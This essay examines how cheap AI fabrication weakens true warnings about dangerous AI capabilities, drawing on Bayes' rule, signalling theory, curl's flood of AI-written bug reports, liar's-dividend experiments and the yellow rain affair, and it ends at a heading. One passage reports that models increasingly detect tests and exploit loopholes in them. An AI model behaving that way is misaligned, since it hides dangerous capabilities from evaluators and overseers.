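# Keeping evidence of dangerous AI capabilities credible when fabrication is cheap

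## Why cheap fakes weaken true warnings

Governments learn about dangerous AI systems mostly from other people. Developers test their models before release, academics and safety institutes probe them afterwards, employees leak documents, and users post chatbot responses. A *warning sign* is evidence that an AI system has, or has used, a capability that could do serious harm. The officials who must act on this evidence almost never witnessed what it describes. For a long time, they could more readily trust a long, coherent and technically detailed record because few people would do the work needed to invent one. AI systems can now write such records in minutes at almost no cost, so a true warning can look exactly like a made-up one.

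Suppose a legislator on a technology committee receives a forty-page transcript by email. In the transcript, a named commercial model plans an attack on a regional power grid, picks the substations and drafts a cover story for its developer. The sender claims to be a contractor who tested the model. The developer says it can find no such conversation. The legislator's staff read the transcript twice and find nothing wrong with it, but they learn very little from that, because anyone with a chatbot could have produced it in an afternoon.

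### Four questions about any piece of evidence

Disputes over dangerous AI involve several kinds of evidence. A transcript records the text that went into a model and the text that came out. In a demonstration, someone gets the system to use the disputed capability in front of witnesses or a camera. A test result is a score on a set task, such as the share of known software flaws that a model managed to exploit. An incident log is an automatic record of what a system did in actual use, including commands and times. An insider document is a memo, message or slide from within the developer.

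The same four questions apply to all of them. *Origin* is who or what produced the evidence, whether the named model, a different model or a person. *Integrity* is whether anyone has altered it since. For example, the contractor might have had a real conversation and then deleted the opening line, which asked for a chapter of a thriller.

*Selection* is whether somebody picked the evidence out of many attempts, and how many they left out. People tend to underestimate how much it matters. If a harmless model produces something alarming once in a thousand conversations, a sender who runs 5,000 conversations has a 99 percent chance of getting at least one alarming result, and can forward only that one.

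*Validity* is whether genuine evidence shows what people claim it shows. To check this, Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. The brief is mainly about exaggerated claims of ability, such as when developers test a model on narrow science questions like the GPQA benchmark and then announce that it reasons like a graduate student. Warnings about dangerous capabilities can be exaggerated in the same way. A transcript may be unaltered, come from the named model, and record the only conversation the sender had with it, yet still describe a plan that the model could not carry out.

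### What fakes do to belief

Forgery, tampering, cherry-picking and misreading all have the same effect: they let alarming evidence appear when there is no danger. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts a number on the damage. In the form that Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, uses, it runs:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

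The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the legislator initially gives the danger a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9. A real danger of this kind would produce such a transcript 80 percent of the time, and without any danger one would surface only 2 percent of the time, because forging it is hard. The ratio is 80/2, or 40, so the odds become 40 to 9 and the legislator's belief rises to about 82 percent.

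Suppose forgery becomes easy enough that a transcript like this surfaces in 40 percent of the harmless cases. The likelihood ratio drops to 80/40, or 2, and the odds that the danger is real become 2 to 9. Belief in the danger then reaches only about 18 percent, even though the transcript is the same and the danger may be real. Of 1,000 such situations, 100 involve a real danger and 900 do not, so the transcript surfaces in 80 dangerous cases and 360 harmless ones.

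| | Fakes are costly | Fakes are cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers that produce a transcript | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Harmless cases that produce a transcript | 18 of 900 | 360 of 900 |
| Chance of danger, given a transcript | 82% | 18% |
| Chance of danger, given no transcript | 2.2% | 3.6% |

The bottom row shows that when fakes are common, the absence of an alarm is also slightly less reassuring.

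Making a true warning more vivid can raise belief only so far. Even if every real danger produced a transcript, the ratio would be only 100/40, and belief would stop at 22 percent. Honest people can't raise it further, because the limit comes from the 40 percent rate at which transcripts appear when there is no real danger. Gathering more evidence works better in principle. Six pieces with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 64 if they are independent, which raises belief to 88 percent. But someone who can fake one transcript can fake six, so the pieces may not be independent.

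Fakes can also harm people who end up believing the truth. *Real Fakes*, a philosophical essay on online misinformation, argues that fakes can undermine the warrant for a belief, roughly the grounds that make it knowledge, even when the belief is true. On this view, a legislator who accepts a genuine transcript when many others are forged has made a lucky guess. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* raises the same worry about video, all of which may become less informative. It also describes the *liar's dividend*, the gain a guilty party makes by calling true evidence fake.

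### When an act is costly enough to believe

Economists have studied for half a century when to believe a stranger who has something to gain. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant is. Applicants can exaggerate without effort, so the employer looks at something that takes effort, such as education. Spence's central point was that a signal separates good applicants from bad ones only if it takes the good ones less effort to acquire. Otherwise, everyone facing the same wages makes the same choice.

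In Spence's example, one group of workers produces 1 unit of value each and the other produces 2. Getting *y* units of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the threshold raises a worker's wage by 1. That isn't worthwhile for the less productive workers if *y*\* is more than 1, but it is for the more productive ones if *y*\*/2 is less than 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, and the workers' choices confirm the employer's belief that those who reach it are more productive.

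For warnings, let B be what a sender gains when others believe the claim. A *costly signal* is then an act that satisfies

cost to the honest sender < B < cost to the faker

A detailed incident log used to separate honest senders from forgers fairly well, because an honest sender only had to copy it while a forger had to invent thousands of consistent entries. When AI reduces that work enough to make forgery worthwhile, both kinds of sender come forward and the log no longer separates them. Requiring a longer log with more screenshots helps only as long as the additional material takes more work to forge than to copy.

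Spence also borrowed a distinction from Robert Jervis's work on international relations between *signals*, which a person can alter, and *indices*, which a person cannot. Much digital evidence used to be close to an index because so few people had the skill to alter it, but it is now closer to a signal.

Researchers have measured how far belief falls when a signal becomes easy to fake, though in a lower-stakes setting. On Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, workers apply with a bid and a written proposal, and tailoring the proposal to the job used to take time. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) found that before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored raised a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring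 no longer predicted which hired workers would complete the job. In a simulation that removed the signal entirely, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of a one-click tool for writing proposals on the same site. The correlation between how well a proposal was tailored and whether the employer replied fell by 52 percent. It also fell for proposals that workers wrote without the tool, because employers could not tell which were which. Employers turned instead to reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22 percent. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages, but they note that the shift may favour established workers over newcomers. Similarly, officials who can no longer judge a warning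 by its content will judge it by its sender, which helps a famous institute much more than an unknown contractor.

Honest senders can also look for evidence that AI does not help to imitate. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models people who prove their ability with an "artifact", such as a written application, and a "hard signal", such as a supervised work trial. Easier imitation raises the standard of artifact that able people must reach, and the extra effort can outweigh what AI saves them, even when the audience can still tell who is able. The most efficient way for them to stand apart is to use the hard signal first and add artifacts only when there is not enough capacity for supervised trials. Adding capacity can leave the audience knowing less, because the company selling the AI may respond by switching from high-ability to low-ability customers and tuning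 its product to them. Vaccari's subject is job applicants and the result depends on how the AI seller sets prices, so it is only a weak argument against inspecting AI developers. But it gives reason to expect that forgers and their suppliers will adapt to whatever checks exist.

### Checks and penalties

If faking itself costs nothing, the cost has to come from somewhere else. Let *p* be the chance that somebody catches a fake and L the loss to the faker when that happens, whether from a ruined career, a lawsuit or a legal penalty for false statements. Faking stops paying when

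cost of faking + *p*L > B

Suppose a warning, if believed, is worth $100,000 to the person who issues it, in funding, publicity or damage to a rival. A researcher with a real finding spends $20,000 documenting it. A convincing fake used to cost $150,000, so only the honest researcher came forward. AI cuts the cost of the fake to $1,000. If checkers catch one fake in ten, the loss from being caught must now exceed $990,000 to deter fakers. If they catch half, it must exceed only $198,000.

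This version assumes that the faker keeps the benefit even after exposure, for example because the vote has already taken place. If the check comes first, a faker who gets caught gains nothing, and the condition weakens to cost of faking + *p*L > (1 − *p*)B. At a detection rate of one half, a loss of $98,000 is then enough. Anonymous senders are harder to deter because they have nothing to lose. With L at zero, checkers would have to catch more than 99 percent of fakes before a $1,000 forgery stopped being worthwhile.

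Heavy penalties also deter honest people. With a fine of $1 million, the researcher in the example stays silent if they think the chance of a wrongful verdict is above 8 percent, because at 8 percent the $20,000 of work plus the expected fine of $80,000 equals the whole benefit. An insider with a true warning but little faith in the tribunal may well think the chance is higher.

The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program used in a huge number of devices, have already faced most of this problem. They invite reports of security flaws and used to pay for good ones, up to $10,000 for a critical flaw. Then AI made alarming reports easy to write. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a May 2025 report that included a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a tool for watching a program run. The supposedly flawed function did not exist in curl, and the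 debugger session was fake. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20 percent of that year's reports were AI-made junk and only about 5 percent had identified real vulnerabilities. By early 2026, he put the share of real flaws at one report in 20 or 30, down from one in six.

Stenberg tried to impose consequences for bad reports and mostly failed. He required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Reporters he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. The maintainers spent a great deal of time on the fakes and caught nearly all of them, but L stayed close to zero. At the start of February 2026 they cut B instead by closing the reward programme.

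In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), however, Stenberg reported that junk reports had stopped being a problem. The share of reports that were confirmed vulnerabilities was back at 15 to 16 percent, even though reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and almost all of them showed signs of AI help. Ending the rewards may have contributed, though Stenberg's early impression in February was that it had made little difference. Better tools are at least as likely a cause, because once an AI system can find real flaws, a true report takes hardly more effort to produce than a false one. So the use of AI in a piece of evidence is not a reason to doubt it. But unlike the legislator, curl's maintainers own the code and can run it to see whether the flaw is there.

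### Talk, silence and exaggeration

Most warnings reach officials as statements alone, without any sacrifice by the sender to back them up. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) places such statements on a scale from cases where lying has no drawback for the speaker to cases where it is impossible. In between, people can lie, but an audit may expose them, falsifying the evidence takes work, or they dislike lying.

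Economists call a warning *cheap talk* when a false one is as easy to send as a true one. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that such messages can still inform, but only coarsely, and that they can be more precise the closer the two sides' interests are. For example, let danger be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The official wants a response that matches the danger, the sender wants one that is 0.1 stronger, and each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the actual response and the one it wants. The sender can then credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 0.3, and the official responds with the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender who sees a danger of exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, and so gains nothing by misreporting. Any finer scale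 would tempt the sender to exaggerate, and the official would stop believing the reports. If the sender wants a response 0.25 stronger, even a two-way report is no longer credible, and the messages carry no information.

Disclosure theory covers the opposite case, in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold between zero and 100 apples. Buyers take a label promising "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. They assume a box without a label is empty. Since the seller expects buyers to assume the lowest number the label allows, the seller discloses the exact number. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, reviews the wider theory of such "persuasion games" and the case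 for laws that compel disclosure.

By this logic, if a developer publishes no test of whether its model helps with biological weapons, we should infer that the model does help. That inference holds only if evidence can't be faked. If a rival could have fabricated its own clean result, the result proves little, and a developer that publishes nothing looks no worse. The apple example also assumes that buyers know the seller has counted the apples, but a developer can choose not to test its model. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal guidance that cautions companies against letting engineers put a design's dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may later read it out in court.

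Kartik finds that in the middle of the scale, almost every sender claims somewhat more than the truth. The audience expects this and discounts every claim, so a sender who reports the plain truth gets less credit than the facts deserve. At the top of the scale, senders cannot go beyond the highest claim available, so those with very serious news and those with fairly serious news make the same claim, however hard it is to lie. The easier lying becomes, the more senders make that claim. "This model could kill thousands of people" is about as high as a warning about AI can go, so people with the gravest true evidence sound the same as others whose evidence is less serious.

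### Who gains from a fake

Many people and organizations could benefit from a false alarm about an AI model. A competitor may want to delay a launch, a foreign state may want to slow another country's industry, and a campaigner may want to advance a bill. Some people only want attention. A developer can also profit from an alarm about its own product, since calling a model too dangerous to release can make it more attractive to investors.

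False reassurance mostly serves the developer and those with money or prestige invested in it. It rarely requires forgery, because the developer runs the tests, keeps the logs and decides which results to publish, and so can mislead by leaving things out. Casper and colleagues cite Bing Chat, the Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the behaviour but never published an account of its cause. Reassurance can also be false when no human is being deceptive. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed before release.

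People who raise alarms often lack access to the model's internal records, and they have the most trouble proving the origin and integrity of their evidence. Developers can prove both whenever they like, so the remaining question for them is how they chose which evidence to show.

### How much evidence to demand before acting

Forgery affects an older argument about how much evidence AI policy needs. One camp wants strong evidence before governments adopt strong rules. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani made the more careful argument that the more a policy commits a government,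 the stronger the evidence should be for the risks it addresses. Martin Casado, an investor, wants regulators to wait until they understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies disclose selectively and fund much of the research, and harms that are new or hard to measure produce little evidence until they occur. They recall that tobacco and fossil fuel interests also asked for more proof, for decades. They distinguish *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from *process* rules, which govern how they go about it, for instance by making them register large models, report incidents and admit independent assessors. Thin evidence may be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because they are designed to produce evidence.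 They answer the objection that process rules burden companies by saying that the leading developers have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. They also answer the objection that process rules lead to stricter ones, saying that this will happen only if the evidence persuades people.

The statements against SB 1047 date from 2024, and more evidence has appeared since. Bengio and colleagues list real cyberattacks in which attackers used AI, and models released in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that they would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. They still describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

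Cheap fakes make the dilemma worse for both camps. People who want to wait for convincing evidence won't get it from a likelihood ratio of 2, and people who want to act early need some protection against invented alarms. The process rules that Casper and colleagues propose help unevenly. Under many of their fifteen measures, developers would write reports about themselves, which are credible only if someone is likely to check them. Independent assessments and whistleblower protections make checking more likely, and letting courts compare one company's records with another's makes false reporting riskier.

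The starting estimate of 10 percent is invented, but the likelihood ratio falls from 40 to 2 whatever the starting estimate. Someone who starts at 1 percent ends at 29 percent after seeing the transcript if fakes are hard to make, and at 2 percent if they are easy to make. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that numerical estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence are meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate them. That is a reasonable objection to any starting estimate for such an unprecedented event, but the transcript is still weaker evidence when fakes are easy to make.

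The legislator's best response also depends on what each measure would cost. A measure is worth taking when the chance of danger exceeds its cost divided by the harm it would avert. Pulling a widely used model off the market might cost half as much as the harm it prevents, so it is justified only if the legislator puts the chance of danger above 50 percent. A belief of 82 percent after reading the transcript would have justified it, but 18 percent does not. Having an *outside evaluator*, someone the developer does not employ, rerun the contractor's prompts on the named model and search the developer's logs might cost a twentieth of the harm it could help avert. A belief of 5 percent is enough to justify that, and the legislator held that belief before the email arrived.

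## Experiments on calling true evidence fake

If the legislator's transcript is genuine, the developer's denial is false, but it is easier to believe because fakes are now easy to make. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019) predicted this effect in *Deep Fakes* and coined the term "liar's dividend" for it. They described two ways a guilty person could use the new technology. One is to fabricate a recording that contradicts the accusation, which is risky because somebody may expose it. The other is to call the genuine recording a fake, which takes no technical skill. That claim becomes more plausible as people learn what AI can do, so educating the public about fakes also helps liars. Chesney and Citron expected people who already wanted to disbelieve an accusation to welcome the excuse.

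They argued their case without measuring anything. The political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) first tested it in *The Liar's Dividend*, which separated two reasons why such a denial might work. One is doubt about the facts. When photographs showed police violence in Catalonia in 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, replied that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and asked for patience. People who can't tell which photos are real may then withhold judgement. The other reason is loyalty. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his derogatory remarks about women and Black people phony, and accused his opponents of using them to hijack a Martin Luther King Day ceremony. Such an accusation gives supporters a reason to rally round, whatever they think of the recordings. Schiff and colleagues expected raising doubt to work best on independents and appealing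 to loyalty to work best on the politician's own party.

### Five experiments with real scandals

Between February 2021 and November 2022, the researchers ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which a former politician had made an offensive remark, typically about race or gender. The experiments used four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. Some participants watched a clip of about ten seconds and others read a transcript. The researchers cropped out broadcasters' banners so that people would react to the politician rather than the news outlet.

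Participants then read a reply that the researchers had written for the politician, except for a control group that saw no reply. In the version meant to create doubt, the politician called the story false and added that "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there" (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*). The rallying version blamed political opponents. All participants then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table shows how much each reply changed the combined rating compared with no reply, in standard deviations. Political psychologists conventionally treat 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

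| Reply | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates doubt | +0.19 | +0.24 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Rallies supporters | +0.15 | +0.21 | no clear effect | +0.14 |

Among people who read the transcript in 2021, 44 percent opposed the politician when the politician stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34 percent after either claim of misinformation. Across all four experiments that used silence as the comparison, the average gain in support when the evidence was text was 0.17 for doubt and 0.21 for rallying. The prediction about who would respond did not hold up well, because rallying raised support by 0.17 in the opposing party as well as by 0.28 in the politician's own.

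The remaining experiment, with 2,996 people in October 2021, compared the claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. Blaming misinformation raised support by 0.10 more than apologizing did. The plain denial did not clearly raise support more than the apology, but the gap between the two denials was only 0.06 and may be due to chance. This is a weakness in the evidence for the liar's dividend, because Chesney and Citron's theory is that denials benefit from public awareness of fakes, and these results don't clearly show that mentioning fakes makes a denial more effective. Schiff and colleagues point out that awareness of fakes may also have made plain denials more effective, which their design could not test.

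Supporting a politician is also different from believing the politician is innocent. In three of the experiments, the claims had no significant effect on whether people believed the story. In the fifth, Schiff and colleagues asked more directly whether the politician had really said the words. When the politician stayed silent, 44 percent thought so, compared with 36 percent after the doubt reply and 35 percent after the rallying reply.

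Some drop in belief after a denial is reasonable. Innocent people nearly always deny an accusation and guilty people sometimes confess, so a denial is weak evidence of innocence. If all innocent politicians and half of guilty ones deny, a denial halves the odds of guilt by Bayes' rule. But if calling evidence fake works, more of the guilty will do it, and each denial should count for less. The experiments each used a single denial, so they can't show whether audiences learn this. And because every scandal was real, they didn't measure how far the same doubt would protect an innocent politician from an invented story.

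The false claims did not reduce trust in the media compared with the politician staying silent. In one experiment, some participants also read a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim, and among them the small gain in support (0.08) disappeared.

### Video after 2022

The weak results against video suggested that people still believed what they saw, but part of the difference may come from the wording. A politician responding to a transcript only had to say that the story was false, while one responding to a clip had to make the bolder claim that somebody had made a deepfake. The data are also at least four years old. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 percent in February 2021 to 8 percent in November 2022, when the rallying reply did work against video. Greater awareness could explain that change, but the second round also took place just after the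 midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high.

Fakes have improved a great deal since then. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), on synthetic evidence in court, cites a large cross-country study in which people often did no better than chance at telling AI-made images, audio and text from human work. People now also doubt genuine footage, even when the person in it has denied nothing. Days after federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, a video surfaced of an earlier encounter between him and federal agents. Adam Rose writes in a commentary for Poynter (2026) that many people who replied to the video online insisted it was AI.

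An experiment from early 2024 shows that a false claim can cast doubt on real video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of an American state politician slurring through a speech. Participants were asked to imagine seeing it on social media, posted with the claim that the speaker was drunk. Half then read an apology from the politician, and half read a statement calling the video a deepfake. On a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided, the study's two clips averaged 5.2 and 4.1 among those who read the deepfake claim, and 4.1 and 3.3 among those who read the apology.

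The claim also raised ratings of the politician's leadership by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, far more than any gain Schiff and colleagues found. But most of that gain probably isn't a liar's dividend. Grohmann and colleagues compared the claim with an apology for being drunk at work, which confirms that the video is real and damages the politician further, and they had no group that read nothing. In their analysis, only 0.2 of the 1.2 points came through the belief that the video was fake. More importantly, people who had just watched a genuine recording were, on average, undecided about it or leaning towards calling it manipulated. Someone would have to repeat the 2021 comparison with a silent control group to find out how much of video's old advantage remains.

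### Warnings about fakes

*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether teaching people about fakes helps them judge evidence, using 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce a false news story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. A second group watched a video in which the same tools made a poem and a picture of a car built from potatoes. A third group watched nothing. All three groups then saw eight headlines with pictures, four genuine and four false and AI-generated, and said whether each event had happened.

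The disinformation video raised the odds that a participant would call an item fake by 16 percent, or about 4 percentage points for someone otherwise equally likely to call it real or fake. Tulin and colleagues found no sign that the increase was confined to the false items. Participants who saw the video got no better at telling true from false, and the whole sample was barely better than chance. Many wrote afterwards that they no longer knew what to believe. The effect is small, though, and a second measure of the general tendency to answer "fake" did not differ significantly between the groups. The video warned about AI, so the result doesn't measure how much AI fakes themselves lower belief in real news.

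More practical training does better, at least for a while. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons on spotting AI-generated images in a study of 1,200 Americans. Without a lesson, people recognized 61 percent of the fakes. Written tips about common errors, such as merged fingers or impossible reflections, raised this to 69 percent, and the same tips with example pictures raised it to 74 percent. A game, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how AI generates images made no significant difference. Tulin and colleagues' video offered a similar explanation, and that approach failed in both experiments.

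Geissler and colleagues conclude that the lessons did not make people more suspicious of real images, but their data leave this uncertain. The group that saw example pictures recognized 80 percent of the real images, against 84 percent in the group without a lesson, and the statistical test could not rule out a loss of more than five points. The illustrated tips still made a participant's judgment that an image was real stronger evidence, raising its likelihood ratio from about 84/39, or 2.2, to about 80/26, or 3.1. Two weeks later the trained groups no longer did significantly better than the untrained one. The tips also depend on mistakes that newer image generators make less often, and visual checks such as counting fingers don't apply to transcripts.

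Other kinds of warning change how much people believe without necessarily making them more accurate. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people in which short warnings cut the persuasive effect of AI on political views by 48 percent, but a warning that weakens all of an AI system's arguments also weakens the accurate ones. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), people rated a policy article as less accurate if a label said that AI had written it, although the label described its origin and not whether it was true. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or another misdeed still influenced viewers who had been told it was fake.

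Whether general suspicion is a mistake depends on how common fakes are. Tulin and colleagues worry about it because most news people see is accurate, so disbelieving it by default causes more errors than trusting it. But a reader who disbelieved every security report sent to curl in 2025 would have been right about 95 percent of the time, though they would have missed every real flaw.

### From scandals to technical warnings

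None of these experiments tested a warning about a dangerous AI system, where false denials might work better or worse. Evidence about AI is mostly text, and false denials worked best against text. Filming the screen would add little, because an invented transcript looks the same on video as a real one. Evidence about AI is also harder to judge. Anyone can recognize an offensive remark and judge the speaker's tone, but few legislators can tell whether a plan to attack a power grid would work, so most have to rely on who sent it.

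People rely on the source even when the content is easy to understand. In March 2024 the news presenter Jonny Gould posted a recording in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Investigators at Beam Mersad found that AI had generated it. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), most people who commented on the post distrusted it, mainly because it clashed with their politics, and only about 10 percent of comments mentioned AI. They were right to distrust it, but the same reasoning would have led them to reject a genuine recording.

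Schiff and colleagues removed clues about the source, so their results fit the unknown contractor better than a respected institute. A trusted source may even benefit from general doubt. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, by Campante, Durante and colleagues, reports a field experiment that made readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung more concerned about misinformation. Their trust in news fell by 0.1 standard deviations, and their trust in the newspaper itself fell too. Yet daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5 percent, and after five months about a third fewer subscribers had cancelled, presumably because readers trusted the alternatives even less. In a dispute over an AI model, the best-known source may be the developer, which is also the party with a reason to deny the evidence.

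Rallying may be weaker in such a dispute, since few people are as loyal to a software company as to a political party. But a developer could still blame a competitor or a campaign group for the "fake", and blaming opponents won politicians some support even from the other side. Officials may be harder to mislead than the survey participants, who answered within minutes, because officials have staff and can wait for more evidence. Even so, if a denial shifted belief among legislators as much as it did in the fifth experiment, 8 or 9 in every hundred would stop believing a true warning, enough to decide a close vote.

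The fact-check that cancelled the politicians' gains would be harder to arrange for a private conversation with an AI model. Reporters can look for the original broadcast of a politician's remark and for people who heard it, but the only other record of the conversation may be on the developer's own servers.

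## Yellow rain: a chemical weapons charge that did not hold

A physical sample should be harder to dismiss than a transcript, because more than one laboratory can test it. The United States had physical evidence in September 1981, when Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using poisons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Speaking in West Berlin, Haig said analysts had found high levels of three mycotoxins, which are poisons that moulds produce. At that point the finding rested on a single sample of leaves and stems from Cambodia. If the accusation was true, the Soviet Union had broken the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972.

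Most of the stories behind the charge came from the Hmong, a highland people whom the CIA had armed against the communists in Laos until 1975. Refugees who reached Thailand described aircraft releasing something, usually yellow, that sounded like rain on the roofs. In *Chemical Warfare in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan*, a report to Congress, Haig (1982) counted 261 attacks and at least 6,504 deaths in Laos, and 124 attacks and 981 deaths in Cambodia. After about 50 samples had tested negative for every known chemical weapon, laboratories tested several of them for trichothecenes, a family of mycotoxins that includes T-2, and four were positive.

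Haig called the conclusion that the toxins came from the Soviet Union "inescapable". American intelligence agencies had been slightly more careful the month before. In a secret estimate that the CIA has since released, they found the case "thoroughly convincing" but conceded that the evidence of the Soviet role was not scientific proof. In November 1982 Haig's successor, Shultz (1982), published an update with the same title, adding toxin findings from victims' blood, urine and tissue, and from Soviet gas masks obtained in Afghanistan.

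### The refugees' accounts

No Western observer saw an attack in Laos or Cambodia, so the charge depended heavily on interviews with refugees. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008), co-written by the charge's leading critic, the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson, describes the interviews an Army medical team conducted in October 1979. The team wanted to speak only to victims and eyewitnesses, so its Hmong interpreters picked refugees who said they had seen an attack. This left out anyone from the same villages who had seen nothing. The questionnaire began by asking about people's health before "this incident", which assumed that an incident had occurred. According to Tucker (2001), in *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*, many refugees thought that helping the Americans would help them gain asylum.

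In November 1983 the State and Defense Departments sent a joint team to Thailand to check the stories. The team went back to earlier witnesses and looked for other people who had been in the same places. A man who had claimed to have seen six people die now said others had told him about it. Another described gassings in front of a group but denied them when the interviewer took him outside alone. A resistance leader had lived for eight years on Phu Bia, the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly taken place, and had never seen one.

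Three families whose houses stood ten metres apart could not agree on the date of an attack to within four months. The Hmong reckoned time by seasons, but earlier interviewers had recorded exact days, presumably after pressing for them. The reported symptoms also varied more than Haig had suggested. The anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin examined the records of 217 interviews and found that 8 percent of respondents mentioned bloody vomiting and only five people described all the symptoms in Haig's account.

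The joint team thought the refugees were sincere but often repeated what they had heard, and that their stories needed outside support. The refugees had good reason to be afraid, since government forces were attacking their villages with aircraft and artillery.

### Pollen

The refugees also handed in leaves, bark and stones with yellow spots a few millimetres across. In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, Britain's chemical defence laboratory, examined one of these samples under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. According to Meselson and Robinson, laboratories in several countries examined at least 100 samples of yellow spots and powders the same way, and all were mostly pollen.

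When American officials disclosed in November 1982 that the samples contained pollen, they described it as part of the weapon. Sharon Watson, the Army intelligence toxicologist who had first suggested mycotoxins, said the wet agent poisoned people through the skin, and that after it dried they would kick up pollen dust of the right size to lodge in their lungs. She called it a "very clever, clever mixture". But the dried spots did not tend to turn into dust. The theory had also not predicted pollen, and officials would have been just as confident without it, so they were no longer using the samples to test the charge.

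Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia and that no two spots contained the same mixture, even on one leaf. A factory product would have been more uniform. In April 1983 Meselson and the botanist Peter Ashton telephoned Thomas Seeley, a Yale biologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, and described the spots. Seeley said they were bee droppings. Later tests supported him by showing that the pollen grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested their contents.

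Nobody in the debate yet knew whether Asian honeybees defecated in large enough groups to look like rain. In March 1984 Seeley, Meselson and the Thai bee specialist Pongthep Akratanakul went to Thailand to find out. Near Chiang Mai, they saw great numbers of bees leave their nests and fly almost too high to see. Over several minutes the bees dropped hundreds of thousands of yellow spots on an acre or more of ground. The joint American team went to check and was also caught in a shower of droppings. When the investigators showed bee droppings to refugees who had reported attacks, the refugees identified them as the poison.

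Villagers in China's Jiangsu province had made the same mistake in 1976, when they too spoke of "yellow rain" and some thought that aircraft had sprayed it. Scientists from Nanjing University found pollen from local plants and no sign that anyone had been poisoned. They published the explanation in 1977, but Western investigators did not learn of it until 1983.

### The toxin tests

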